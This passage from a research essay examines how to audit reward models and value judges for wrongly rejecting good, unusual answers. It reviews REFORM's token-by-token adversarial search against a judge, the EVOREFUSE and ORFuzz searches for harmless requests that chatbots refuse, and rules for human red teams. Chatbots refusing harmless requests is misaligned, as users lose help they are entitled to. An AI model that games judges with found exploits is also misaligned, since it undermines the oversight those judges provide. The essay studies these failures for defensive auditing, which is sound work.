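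Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Suppose people's ratings of each answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the observed averages. If the answers are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that correlation falls to about 0.71. To measure a judge's own error, an auditor should compare its correlation with the one a perfect judge would achieve on the same answers.

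Disagreement is also only a rough guide to novelty. People may disagree about two conventional love poems because their tastes differ, and they may all like a joke none of them has heard before. The finding by Jiang and colleagues therefore supports including contested items, but it doesn't show that judges score novel answers too low.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute other parts of the same work: that models' metaphors for time fall into just two clusters, that the similarity between answers was measured against a demanding enough baseline, and that only changes to training can make answers more diverse. They do not address how closely judges' scores follow human ratings, so their re-evaluation is not evidence for or against that finding.

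### How discussion differs from approval on reflection

Approval on reflection requires more of the relevant facts and more time to think, and discussion gives experts a little of both. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better information could settle most of these cases, and a colleague can often supply the information.

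Other disagreements may be harder to settle by discussion. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. Discussion can bring out the reasons for these expectations, but it may take an experiment to show which is right. Another 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. In one conversation, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while a colleague disliked it for lacking novelty. Both kept their preferences after hearing each other out, and more reflection might not have changed that, because well-informed people can value different things.

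Ten minutes per proposal also gives experts little time to change their minds about a strange idea. An auditor could ask them to score the unusual proposals again a week later, after reading the best case for and against each one. If the scores shift mostly in one direction, the first round was a poor substitute for reflection. If the scores don't change, the auditor has somewhat more reason to trust them, although the experts may still share a blind spot that more reading wouldn't remove.

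Approval on reflection may refer to everyone a plan affects, whereas TASTE consulted ten researchers from one field. Such a panel is reasonable for judging technical merit, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new way of running a city is good.

### Turning TASTE into a vetted set of unusual good proposals

An audit could keep TASTE's method of collecting opinions, but experts would need to give absolute verdicts. TASTE's five-point scale already comes close, because each score refers to an outside standard. An auditor could count a proposal as good if it gets at least a 4 from one researcher in each of two separate discussion pairs.

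Few proposals would pass, because only 14% of researchers' scores were a 4 or 5. If two researchers always agreed, 14% of proposals would qualify, but if their scores were unrelated, only 2% would. Finding 100 good proposals would therefore mean reading about 700 to 5,000. If four researchers each spent ten minutes on every proposal, this would take roughly 480 to 3,400 hours. Screening the proposals with a model would save researchers time, but the test set would then lack any good proposals the model wrongly rejected.

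Second, the auditor would have to recruit unusual proposals deliberately. The auditor could ask researchers for ideas that they rate highly but expect colleagues to dismiss, then have other researchers vet them. Models can also supply candidates, if the auditor looks beyond their most common answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Changing the prompt also increased the variety. An idea that is rare among model answers may still be familiar to specialists, so someone has to check it against existing work in the field.

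The auditor could keep contested proposals that at least one expert strongly supports after discussion, and report them separately from proposals with broad support. The labels in the contested group will contain more errors, and the worked audit shows how labelling errors change a rate.

Third, each unusual proposal needs to be paired with an ordinary one that has the same expert score, a similar topic and the same format. Without this pairing, an auditor can't tell whether a judge rejected a proposal for being unusual or for some other feature, such as difficult prose. TASTE's shared format removes many differences in style. The set should also include bad unusual proposals, to detect a judge that rewards every unusual idea.

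The developer would then run the judge on the whole set before and after hardening. If the false rejection rate rose from 30% to 50% for unusual good proposals and from 10% to 15% for the ordinary good proposals paired with them, hardening would have raised the rate for unusual proposals by 15 percentage points beyond the five-point increase for good proposals in general.

### Where unusual proposals about values could come from

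Research proposals test whether a judge can recognise promising technical work. A value judge also has to assess proposals about how people should treat one another, so an audit needs unusual examples of those too. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is one possible source. It takes 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and adds two alternatives. A compromise keeps an important aim from each side. A reframed alternative changes the conflict itself, for example by adding a new principle or a person the original options left out.

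In an invented example, a doctor must either report a colleague's mistake or keep quiet. A compromise would be to report the mistake without naming the colleague. A reframed alternative would be to ask the affected patient what kind of disclosure would help. Reframed alternatives are closer to the novelty that matters here because they introduce a consideration missing from the original choice.

Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote those for the other 143. People and 15 language models then chose one of the four options in each dilemma. The table shows how often they picked the alternatives.

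| | Human-written compromise | Human-written reframing | GPT-5-written compromise | GPT-5-written reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| 15 language models | 25.9% | 15.0% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

People chose human-written alternatives about as often as GPT-5's (60.4% and 62.2% of the time). Language models chose human-written alternatives 41.0% of the time and GPT-5's 82.0% of the time. If judges undervalue human-written ideas in this way, TASTE would not detect this error, because all its proposals are model-written.

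The comparison can't establish that authorship caused the difference, because the two sources covered different dilemmas, and GPT-5's may have had better alternatives available. In a separate evaluation, people generally preferred alternatives from three leading models to the human-written ones, although the models' suggestions were sometimes less practical. Human authorship therefore doesn't guarantee that an alternative is good, and Choi and colleagues did not ask whether each one was good in absolute terms. A model that chooses another option may have judged it only slightly better.

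Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that have human-written ones, which provides much of the material for a fairer test. An auditor could rewrite both sets in a common style, then show people and judges the same dilemma twice, once with the human-written alternatives and once with a model's. Before that, experts and people with a stake in the dilemma could vet the alternatives, and others could rate how unusual each one is. If a judge still chose the human-written alternatives less often than people did, neither the dilemma nor the prose style could easily explain the gap.

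## Searching for good answers that a judge scores low

An auditor who assembles a vetted set has to guess in advance which good answers the judge might reject. Alternatively, a program can use the judge's scores to guide the search, by writing variations on good answers and then further varying the ones the judge scores low. Adv-RM already searches this way for bad answers that score too high.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that looks for bad answers a reward model scores high and good answers it scores low, then retrains the model on both.

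### How REFORM builds a wrongly rejected answer

REFORM starts from ordinary preference data, with a preferred answer (y₊) and a rejected one (y₋) for each prompt x. A new answer y₊′ is a find if it is still the kind of answer people prefer and

r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋),

where r is the judge's score. In other words, a good answer loses to a worse one.

The search writes y₊′ one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It uses the judge and an "aligned" policy, which has learned from the same preferences to write preferred answers. Each token takes three steps:

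1. The policy lists its k likeliest next tokens, given the prompt and the text so far. Pathmanathan and Huang set k to 5.
2. The judge scores the unfinished answer with each of those tokens added.
3. The search picks a token that lowers the score and is still reasonably likely.

The policy's list is meant to keep the answer good, while the judge's scores steer it toward rejection. Reward models learn from complete answers, so the score for a partial answer only roughly predicts the final score. Pathmanathan and Huang call scoring partial answers "theoretically imperfect" but cite earlier work in which it worked well enough.

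The reverse procedure looks for bad answers with high scores. A policy trained on the same data with the labels swapped proposes tokens, and the search picks those that raise the score.

Chasing low scores alone can produce incoherent text, so the rule includes a fluency term. The 2025 version prints the rule as

choose the token that minimises r + α log π,

where π is the probability the policy gives the token and α is a positive weight. The sign is wrong. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimising this sum favours unlikely tokens. Suppose two tokens both lead to a score of −1, α is 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50% and 5%. The sums are −1.7 and −4.0, and the rule picks the unlikely token. With a minus sign they are −0.3 and 2.0, and it picks the likely one.

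Pathmanathan and Huang print the minus sign in a 2026 workshop version. The error probably didn't affect their results, because the code in the 2025 version favours likely tokens. That code also samples from the five candidates instead of always taking the best one, so a second run can produce different answers.

### What the search found

Pathmanathan and Huang used Mistral 7B, a small open model, for both the judge and the policy. They trained on two preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (42,537 pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (75,077 pairs), and tested on 512 examples from each. They measured how good an answer was by its harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated how harmful each new answer was, and the closer its rating was to that of the original preferred answer, the more appropriate it was considered.

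The success rates appear only on radar charts without printed values, so the ranking of methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. REFORM was better at finding preferred answers with wrong scores than two methods that don't consult the judge while writing. One asks a language model to change the text at random, and the other asks it to change a named quality, such as clarity or relevance. These two methods found bad answers with high scores but failed to find good answers with low ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that finding such good answers depends on access to the particular judge.

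That is plausible, but the comparison favours REFORM. The named-quality method prompts the language model to make the preferred answer *worse* than the rejected one. If the model succeeds, the low score is correct and there is no error to find. REFORM also had more access to the judge. Each method got one attempt per example, but REFORM consults the judge five times per token, or up to 2,560 times for an answer of 512 tokens. A fairer comparison would use a method that makes 2,560 random changes and keeps the lowest-scoring answer that is still good.

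The charts also show the share of answers that scored too low separately from their average appropriateness. Suppose 80% of the new answers scored below the rejected one and 80% were appropriate. Between 60% and 80% could be both low-scoring and appropriate, and only those are false rejections.

In one printed example of the errors the search exposes, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer suggests glitter and scores 3.2, while the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM found a rambling, misspelled refusal that scores −3.6. Both the refusal and the glitter suggestion are harmless, but few people would call the refusal a good answer.

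In a clearer case from the workshop version, a judge built on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B scored a refusal to help sell LSD at −0.6, apparently because it was in Chinese, while English tips on making the sale scored 1.2. The judge was wrong about safety, although a Chinese reply is little use to someone who asked in English. These examples are odd in form, such as stray capitals, padding or an unexpected language, but contain no unusual ideas.

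### What retraining on the finds did

REFORM can also harden a judge. Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs on which the judge was most confidently correct and searched around each pair for bad answers it scored high and good answers it scored low. They added these answers to the training data with corrected labels and retrained the judge from scratch. Adv-RM adds only attacks labelled "rejected", whereas REFORM also adds good answers labelled "preferred", which might protect against false rejections.

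However, people did not check the new labels. The method is supposed to keep only answers that the judge scored wrongly, yet both training sets grew by 10%, exactly the growth expected if every search succeeded and added two answers for each selected pair. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their search for bad answers often failed, so some of the added pairs may not have corrected an error by the judge.

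Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 examples in each test, that is three and about nine fewer correct choices, and chance could explain both. Training the existing judge further on only the examples found by the search did far more damage, lowering accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.51%, when guessing would get about 50%.

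To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter the preferred answers by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating those words or misspelling them. They then measured how much less often the altered answers beat the rejected ones. This comes close to measuring false rejections, at least for good answers with an odd form. In the version published in 2026, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%, although robustness to capitalisation fell slightly.

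The test alters only preferred answers, so a judge that had learned to like padding would also pass. Some printed scores suggest that this happened:

| Answer | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of what crack cocaine is | −19.6 | 6.1 |
| Opinion on wearing the burka | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| The same opinion, padded | −15.4 | 4.5 |
| Advice on robbing a petrol station | −13.4 | −4.8 |

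(For the two burka rows, the original table labels the last column "Rejected Reward", but it appears to hold the retrained judge's scores.) Retraining fixed a glaring error on the factual question about cocaine, but the judge still scored the padded opinion above the clean one. In another example, an answer full of pointless repetition scored 8.75, against 3.39 for the original. The robbery advice also gained more than eight points, though its score stayed negative. An auditor would need to alter bad answers in the same ways to see whether the judge had become fairer or had just raised its scores in general.

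A judge that rejects unusual answers more often should also make the policy's output less varied. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained Mistral policies on BeaverTails with two common methods, answers to the same prompt became slightly less varied in meaning under the retrained judge than under the original. With the Qwen judge, they found no difference. The effect is too small and inconsistent to attribute to false rejections, but tracking it takes little effort.

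### Searches for harmless requests that models refuse

Similar searches look for harmless requests that chatbots refuse, adapting to the model under test where a fixed set cannot. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, breed such requests. GPT-4o rewrites a starting request in several ways, for example by adding alarming words, a suspicious setting or extreme emotion. It also writes a reason why each version is harmless, and a second GPT-4o prompt checks that reason. The search then scores every version that passes:

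fitness = average over sampled replies of [log P(the reply is a refusal) + λ × (mean log-probability per token of the reply)]

The first term is high when a separate classifier labels the replies as refusals, and the second is high when the target model wrote them with confidence. GPT-4o combines the fittest requests into new ones, and the best candidate usually becomes the next starting point. The search occasionally accepts a weaker one to avoid getting stuck.

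Wu and colleagues used this method to build a set of 582 requests. Across nine models, the average refusal rate was 85% higher than on the next-best test set. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 similar requests with suitable replies. This produced up to 30% fewer false refusals than training on the next-best data, without making the model less safe.

*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows from fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of altered inputs. Its search is divided among eight safety categories and uses a reasoning model to improve its rewriting instructions based on which changes work. A judge model then decides whether each request is harmless and whether the reply refuses it. Unlike EVOREFUSE's checker, this judge was trained on human labels, covering about 2,000 request-and-reply pairs.

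Human labels matter because automated checks can be badly wrong. Twenty raters read a sample of prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench, which are supposed to be harmless, and by majority vote judged about half of the sample harmful. One prompt was a request for ways to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". The raters also disagreed, and split evenly over a request for a convincing replica degree to use as a prop. If models vetted the good novel answers used to test a value judge, some of the judge's apparent false rejections could be just as doubtful.

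### Why the number of finds is not a rate

One confirmed case of a good answer scored low proves that the judge makes that kind of error, but even a thousand cases don't show how common the error is, because the search was designed to find them. A single weakness, such as marking down answers that use capital letters, can produce a practically unlimited number of cases.

On average, 6.98% of the tests ORFuzz generated were confirmed false refusals, a measure of how productive the search was. The team collected 1,855 of the finds into a test set and ran it on ten models, where the average refusal rate was 63.56%. This second figure measures how well the finds carry over to other models. Neither figure estimates how often users meet a false refusal.

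A search that finds no wrongly rejected answers is weak evidence that a judge is sound. Suppose 2% of the candidates in a search are good and unusual, and the judge rejects half of those but no other good answers. Its false rejection rate on good, unusual answers is 50%, yet each candidate has only a 1% chance of exposing an error. A search through 100 candidates would find no errors 37% of the time. If only 0.2% of the candidates are good and unusual, a search through 1,000 would also find none 37% of the time.

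Mistakes in checking answers can distort the count in the other direction. Suppose a search produces 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. A model checks them and passes all the good answers and ten of the bad ones, so only about 1% of the answers it passes are bad. Now suppose the judge rejects 2% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones. The search would yield 27 apparent false rejections, but only 18 would be real, because the judge was right to reject the other nine. A better judge that rejected only two of the good answers and the same nine bad ones would still appear to make 11 errors. The fewer good answers a judge rejects, the more an auditor needs people to confirm the apparent false rejections.

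### Comparing searches before and after hardening

Searching for good answers that a judge scores low doesn't show how often the judge makes this mistake, but an auditor can use the search to compare judges. The auditor would run it from scratch against the original judge and the hardened one, with the same prompts, policy and number of judge calls. People who don't know which judge was used would then check every apparent case, and the auditor would compare the number confirmed for each judge.

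The auditor should run a new search on the hardened judge as well as rescoring the answers found with the old one. The developer may have trained on those answers, and they won't reveal errors that hardening introduced. If the developer hardened the judge with REFORM, the auditor should also use a different search method, since the new judge has already been trained on the kinds of answers REFORM tends to find.

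The auditor can then score each group of finds with both judges. In this invented example, each search checks 1,000 candidates:

| | Confirmed finds | Original judge wrong | Hardened judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search against the original judge | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Search against the hardened judge | 60 | 18 | 60 |

The hardened judge fixed 28 of the 40 old errors, but it also rejected 42 good answers that the original had scored correctly. Some of this change would happen without hardening, because each search picks out the mistakes of one particular judge, and two judges trained on the same data from different random starting points would disagree on some answers. Searching against a copy retrained without the attacks would show how much of the change is due to hardening.

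The rise from 40 to 60 isn't conclusive either. If the finds are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 60) = 10, so the gap of 20 is only two standard errors. Near-duplicates among the finds make the rise even less certain. The auditor should group finds with the same cause and report the number of groups as well as the number of finds.

### Why these searches miss novel answers

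REFORM builds every answer from tokens to which the aligned policy assigns high probability. Likely tokens can still produce strange text, as the garbled refusals show, but the search does not favour new ideas. If the policy is completing "Time is a", its top five words might include "river" and "thief" but leave out "pickpocket", so the search would never test the judge on that metaphor.

Lengthening the list is unlikely to solve this. Pathmanathan and Huang found that raising k to 10 or more exposed more high-scoring bad answers but made the text less readable, so they kept k at 5. An auditor would do better to give the policy an outline of an unusual proposal that people have already judged to be good, and let the search vary only the wording. If every version scored below a worse proposal, the idea itself would probably be causing the low scores. If only some did, the wording would matter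 more.

The quality check has a similar gap, because the scale that Gemini and GPT-4 used gives its best mark to a reply that declines a harmful request and doesn't measure whether the reply is useful. This may be why the shampoo refusal could count as a preferred answer. A broader check by another model might help, but that model could share the judge's bias against unusual ideas and reject good answers that the search found.

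### Rules for a human red team

A red team, a group of people who try to make a system fail, could do this search instead. Redwood's contractors worked this way when they looked for injuries that a classifier missed. Here the team would look for good, unusual answers that a value judge rejects.

The organisers should define what counts as a find before anyone starts searching. A reasonable definition is a good answer that scores below a clearly worse answer to the same prompt, by more than a margin set in advance. The organisers should supply the worse answers themselves. Otherwise, searchers could pick one almost as good as their own answer and call a close decision an error.

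Each searcher would get a fixed number of hours and of scores from the judge. When a searcher submits a good answer that scored below a worse one, an editor would rewrite both in the same plain style, and the judge would score them again. If the good answer now wins, the judge was probably reacting to form. Such cases are still worth recording, but separately from those in which the judge seems to reject the idea.

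Specialists from outside the judge's development team would then compare the two answers. They wouldn't see any scores or know which answer a searcher had submitted, and some pairs would be ones the judge had ranked correctly. If the two answers were equally good and reviewers chose at random, three reviewers would all pick the submitted one 12.5% of the time, and five would do so about 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree keeps accidental confirmations rare, but it also discards good answers that divide experts, which the organisers should report separately.

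Payment affects what people look for. Searchers could receive an hourly wage plus a bonus for each confirmed find, with a larger bonus for a new kind of error than for a variation on a known one. Without the wage, they would have reason to stick to easy tricks with punctuation. The number of submissions also needs a limit, because even if reviewers mistakenly confirmed only 3% of worthless submissions, a hundred of them would earn about three bonuses. Reviewers should receive the same fee whatever they decide.

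Half the searchers would start with the original judge and half with the hardened one, without knowing which was which, and then switch. Redwood's contractors took twice as long to find a failure after hardening, which was an improvement because they were looking for missed injuries. In a search for false rejections, a shorter time after hardening would be the warning sign. Suppose searchers spend 200 hours on each judge and find an error every two hours before hardening and every 90 minutes after it. They would find 100 errors with the original and 133 with the hardened one, a difference of 33 with a standard error of about 15, so a smaller project could easily miss the change.

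The same people could also help estimate a rate if they work without seeing any scores. Searchers would write answers they believe to be good and unusual, reviewers would vet them, and then the judge would score them against the worse answers. Because nobody would have picked these answers for their low scores, the share the judge rejects is a false rejection rate for answers of this kind. If the judge rejected 40 of 200 vetted answers, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%.

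## Grant proposals scored against their novelty

People have to confirm that an unusual answer is good before its rejection can count as an error, but they may mark unusual work down themselves. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested medical researchers for this bias in a real grant competition. They reported the results in a working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), and, with a different analysis, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016).

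A US medical school asked for research ideas on a hormonal disease. It offered 12 prizes of $2,500 and received 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for impact, for a total of 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

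Administrators usually choose grant reviewers by subject, so an unusual proposal may go to reviewers who are stricter or know less about it. In this study, the team randomly divided the proposals into ten sets and randomly assigned each evaluator one set. Novel and familiar proposals therefore faced the same mix of evaluators, apart from chance differences. The two groups may still differ in quality, because novelty is part of the proposal and can't be randomly assigned.

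### Counting new pairs of keywords

A trained librarian gave each proposal keywords from the fixed list used to index medical papers, about 12 on average. The team then took every pair of keywords in a proposal and checked whether the two had appeared together in any of the roughly 21 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For a proposal with N keywords,

novelty = (pairs never seen together before) / (N(N − 1)/2).

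Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with ten new pairs has a novelty of about 0.15. The average was 0.16 and the maximum 0.47.

This number doesn't depend on the evaluators' opinions, which makes it suitable for an audit, but it misses some kinds of novelty. An original experiment on a familiar topic can score zero, and a pair may be new only because the two topics have little to do with each other. The team also points out that a fixed list has no keyword for an entirely new concept. To use the method on plans for a city, an auditor would need a similar list of topics and someone other than the judge to assign them. (Metrics based on how predictable a text is avoid this step.)

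### How much novelty lowered a proposal's rank

In the working paper, each standard deviation increase in novelty (0.11) lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points. To translate this into ranks, Boudreau and colleagues subtracted 0.24 points from each proposal's score in turn and checked how far the proposal fell. Proposals fell an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points.

The estimate is less certain than it would be with 2,130 independent observations, because all the scores for a proposal share one novelty value. A cautious calculation therefore counts each of the 150 proposals as one observation. The proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.44, so the standard error is about 1.44/√150, or 0.12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the penalty then runs from almost zero to nearly half a point.

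The working paper describes a roughly steady decline in scores as novelty increased, but in the published version, scores rose at first and then fell. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the overall penalty. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern in a professional service firm, where research projects of intermediate novelty were the most likely to get funding. If a judge behaves this way, a straight line fitted to its scores could hide a severe penalty on the most novel items.

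The published penalty for novelty depends heavily on statistical controls. With controls for topic, the author's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one. Without controls, the gap was 0.25 points, which chance could explain.

### Experts were harsher on work close to their own

Boudreau and colleagues also measured how closely each proposal's keywords matched those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings (0.86 to 1.10, depending on the controls). Since the team assigned evaluators at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowers scores.

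Their explanation is that specialists notice more faults, such as a method that won't work, while outsiders see mainly the appeal of the goal.

The closeness of an evaluator's expertise to a proposal affected scores separately from the proposal's novelty, and the closest evaluators penalised novelty about as much as the others did. An auditor who overlooks closeness could mistake its effect for bias against novelty. If the auditor sends unusual proposals to specialists in their area and ordinary ones to generalists, the unusual ones could score up to a point lower even if nobody is biased against novelty.

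### Why a novelty penalty is not a false rejection rate

A false rejection rate needs a count of good proposals, and nobody knew which of the 150 were good. In an invented example, a panel accepts 20 of 100 familiar proposals and 10 of 100 novel ones, and all the accepted proposals are good. The same decisions fit two very different situations:

| | Good familiar proposals | Good novel proposals | False rejection rate, familiar | False rejection rate, novel |
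|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel ideas are good less often | 20 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Novel ideas are good equally often | 20 | 20 | 0% | 50% |

A panel can wrongly reject good novel proposals even if it doesn't penalize novelty. If it accepted 20 novel and 20 conventional proposals, but 40 of the novel ones were good, it would still reject at least half of the good novel proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues tried to control for proposal quality using applicants' track records, assuming that better researchers write better proposals. The working paper added 27 measures of publications and citations, and the novelty penalty barely changed. Novelty and these measures together explained 71% of the variation in scores due to differences between proposals. The team took this as reassurance that they had left out little of the proposals' quality.

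That figure is less reassuring than it looks because the team had track records for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or about 49 proposals at 14 scores each. Even 27 meaningless measures would explain more than half of the variation among 49 proposals by chance. A track record also describes the researcher, and a very good researcher can have an unusual idea that is unlikely to work.

Boudreau and colleagues think the evaluators misunderstood the novel proposals. People judging something far from what they know tend to rely on familiar patterns that no longer apply, which would explain why the most novel proposals were penalised most. The team found evidence against two other explanations. If evaluators had been protecting their own research, those working closest to a novel proposal should have treated it differently, but they didn't. If novelty had simply made scoring harder, the scores for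 novel proposals should have varied more, but they didn't. Another result in the working paper fits the team's explanation. Evaluators with more publications penalised novelty more heavily, but less so when the proposal was close to their own field, where they could presumably understand it better.

The evaluators may also have been right to score novel proposals lower. Boudreau and colleagues cite Lee Fleming's research on patents, which found that new combinations of technologies succeeded less often on average but produced more breakthroughs. Experienced researchers may have learned this and marked novel ideas down accordingly. If a familiar project has a 50% chance of a benefit worth 6 points and a novel one has a 20% chance of a benefit worth 9, their expected benefits are 3 and 1.8 points, so a funder who wants the most benefit on average should prefer the familiar project. The scores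 would look much the same if evaluators shared a misunderstanding of novel work, since evaluators of all sorts would mark it down in either case.

The team replies that accurate evaluators would have given riskier proposals more varied scores. This reply is weak, because evaluators can agree that an idea has a one-in-five chance of success and all give it the same low score.

The wording of the question is better evidence that the discount was unsound. Evaluators were asked to score the impact of research "that successfully addressed the questions", so the chance of failure should not have affected the score. They rated feasibility separately, and those ratings explained only 23% of the novelty penalty. However, feasibility and impact ratings had a correlation of 0.69, which suggests that evaluators did not judge the two separately. Novel ideas might also have less impact on average even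 when they succeed. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out a real difference in expected results.

### When reviewers reward novelty

Reviewers don't always penalise novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied about 27,000 papers submitted to 49 journals and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in each reference list were. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Nearly half of the papers rejected by one of the journals, *Cell*, are missing from the data, mostly because the researchers couldn't trace them to a later publication. If rejected novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere than other rejected papers, more of them will be missing, and journals will appear more favourable to novelty than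 they are.

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers respond differently to novelty in proposals and finished papers because the papers include results. A surprising idea conflicts with what reviewers already believe, so even unbiased reviewers may doubt it at the proposal stage. In a finished paper, researchers can answer those doubts with evidence. A value judge might likewise accept an unusual answer that includes a proof or test results but reject an equally unusual plan, so an audit should test plans and finished work separately.

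Risk can also be mistaken for novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding cycles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Riskier research was less likely to be renewed, even though more novel research was more likely to be. On four measures of risk, such as moving away from one's earlier work, the riskiest tenth had renewal rates 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points below those of the safest tenth. All these grants had already been funded once, so the study can't show how panels treated novel proposals that were never funded. Still, an auditor should have experts rate risk separately from novelty, or a judge that penalizes risky plans may appear to penalize new ones.

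Other evidence on grants is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises work that found lower ratings for novel proposals and for novel scientists applying to a Swiss programme. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at one foundation. The paper treats this as support for the view that funders prefer conventional ideas, but finding no association is not evidence that the foundation penalised novelty.

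### Running the experiment on a judge

An automated judge can score every proposal, so the auditor doesn't need to assign evaluators. The auditor should instead randomise everything else that might affect a score, such as the order in which the judge sees two proposals, the editor who puts each proposal into the standard format, and the weaker proposal it competes against.

The auditor can randomise whether an idea looks novel, though not how novel it is. Half of the copies of a proposal could describe its approach as common practice and the other half as untried. If the judge scores the "untried" copies lower, it is reacting to the label, since the copies are otherwise the same. This test doesn't measure how the judge treats unusual ideas that carry no label, so the auditor still needs proposals that differ in real novelty.

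Those proposals should come from a vetted set whose quality does not depend on the judge's opinion. The auditor would divide them into novelty bands, match the bands on quality, and calculate how many good proposals the judge accepts in each. Several bands are better than one overall slope, because the penalty may affect only the most novel items. In an invented example with 100 good proposals per band:

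| Novelty | Accepted before hardening | Accepted after hardening | Rise in false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 77 | 3 points |
| Medium | 82 | 78 | 4 points |
| High | 70 | 55 | 15 points |

Before hardening, the judge already rejected more of the highly novel proposals. Imperfect matching on quality could explain that gap, but it less easily explains the later 15-point rise, because the same 100 proposals appear in both columns.

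The comparison has to use proposals known to be good, because a steeper novelty penalty across all proposals could mean that the judge improved. If the original judge overrated bad novel proposals and hardening corrected this, the average score for novel proposals would fall even if no good one lost a point. The auditor should also draw the same curve for bad proposals and check whether acceptance fell there too.

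The cause of a rise in rejections also needs checking. If hardening lowered every score by the same amount, rejections could rise most among highly novel proposals simply because more of them were already close to the acceptance threshold. Those rejections would still be errors, but resetting the threshold might fix most of them. If the novel proposals also fell behind equally good familiar ones in the ranking, resetting the threshold would not be enough to fix the errors.

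The number of proposals matters more than the number of times the judge scores each one. Scoring each proposal 50 times reduces random variation in the judge's answers, but if only 20 proposals are highly novel, the sample size for that group is still 20.

### What this means for using experts as a check

If the novelty penalty is an error, even a small penalty can remove many good items from a vetted set. Suppose an auditor counts the top 8% of proposals as good, matching the share that won prizes in the competition. For proposals two standard deviations more novel than average, the penalty in the working paper is about 0.48 points, or a third of the standard deviation of average scores. If those scores follow a bell curve and 8% of these proposals deserve to pass, only about 4% will. A judge with the same bias would also reject the good proposals that were left out, and the audit would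 record those rejections as correct.

Adding more experts would not solve this, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but not a bias the whole panel shares. Asking experts to rate a proposal's value if it works separately from its chance of working would at least show whether a low score reflects doubts about its value or its chances. The auditor also has to decide beforehand whether "good" means worth trying or likely to succeed, since a long shot may be worth trying even though it will probably fail.

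Experts should score alone before they see anyone else's opinion. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research proposals, saw scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Discussion like that in TASTE may therefore push scores down, even if it also clears up misreadings. An auditor who keeps scores from before and after discussion can check whether unusual proposals lose more points than ordinary ones.

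The auditor should keep the individual scores as well as the averages, to check whether reviewers disagree more about novel proposals. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) argues that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, which puts them at a disadvantage when funders use a simple average. Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement about novel proposals, so this may not happen everywhere.

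## Short stories scored against their predictability

New keyword pairs can measure novelty in medical proposals because medicine has a standard list of topics. Fiction has no such list, so researchers often measure how predictable a text is to a language model instead. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) used this measure to test whether ordinary training makes a judge prefer predictable writing. A judge with that preference would tend to mark down good stories for being unusual.

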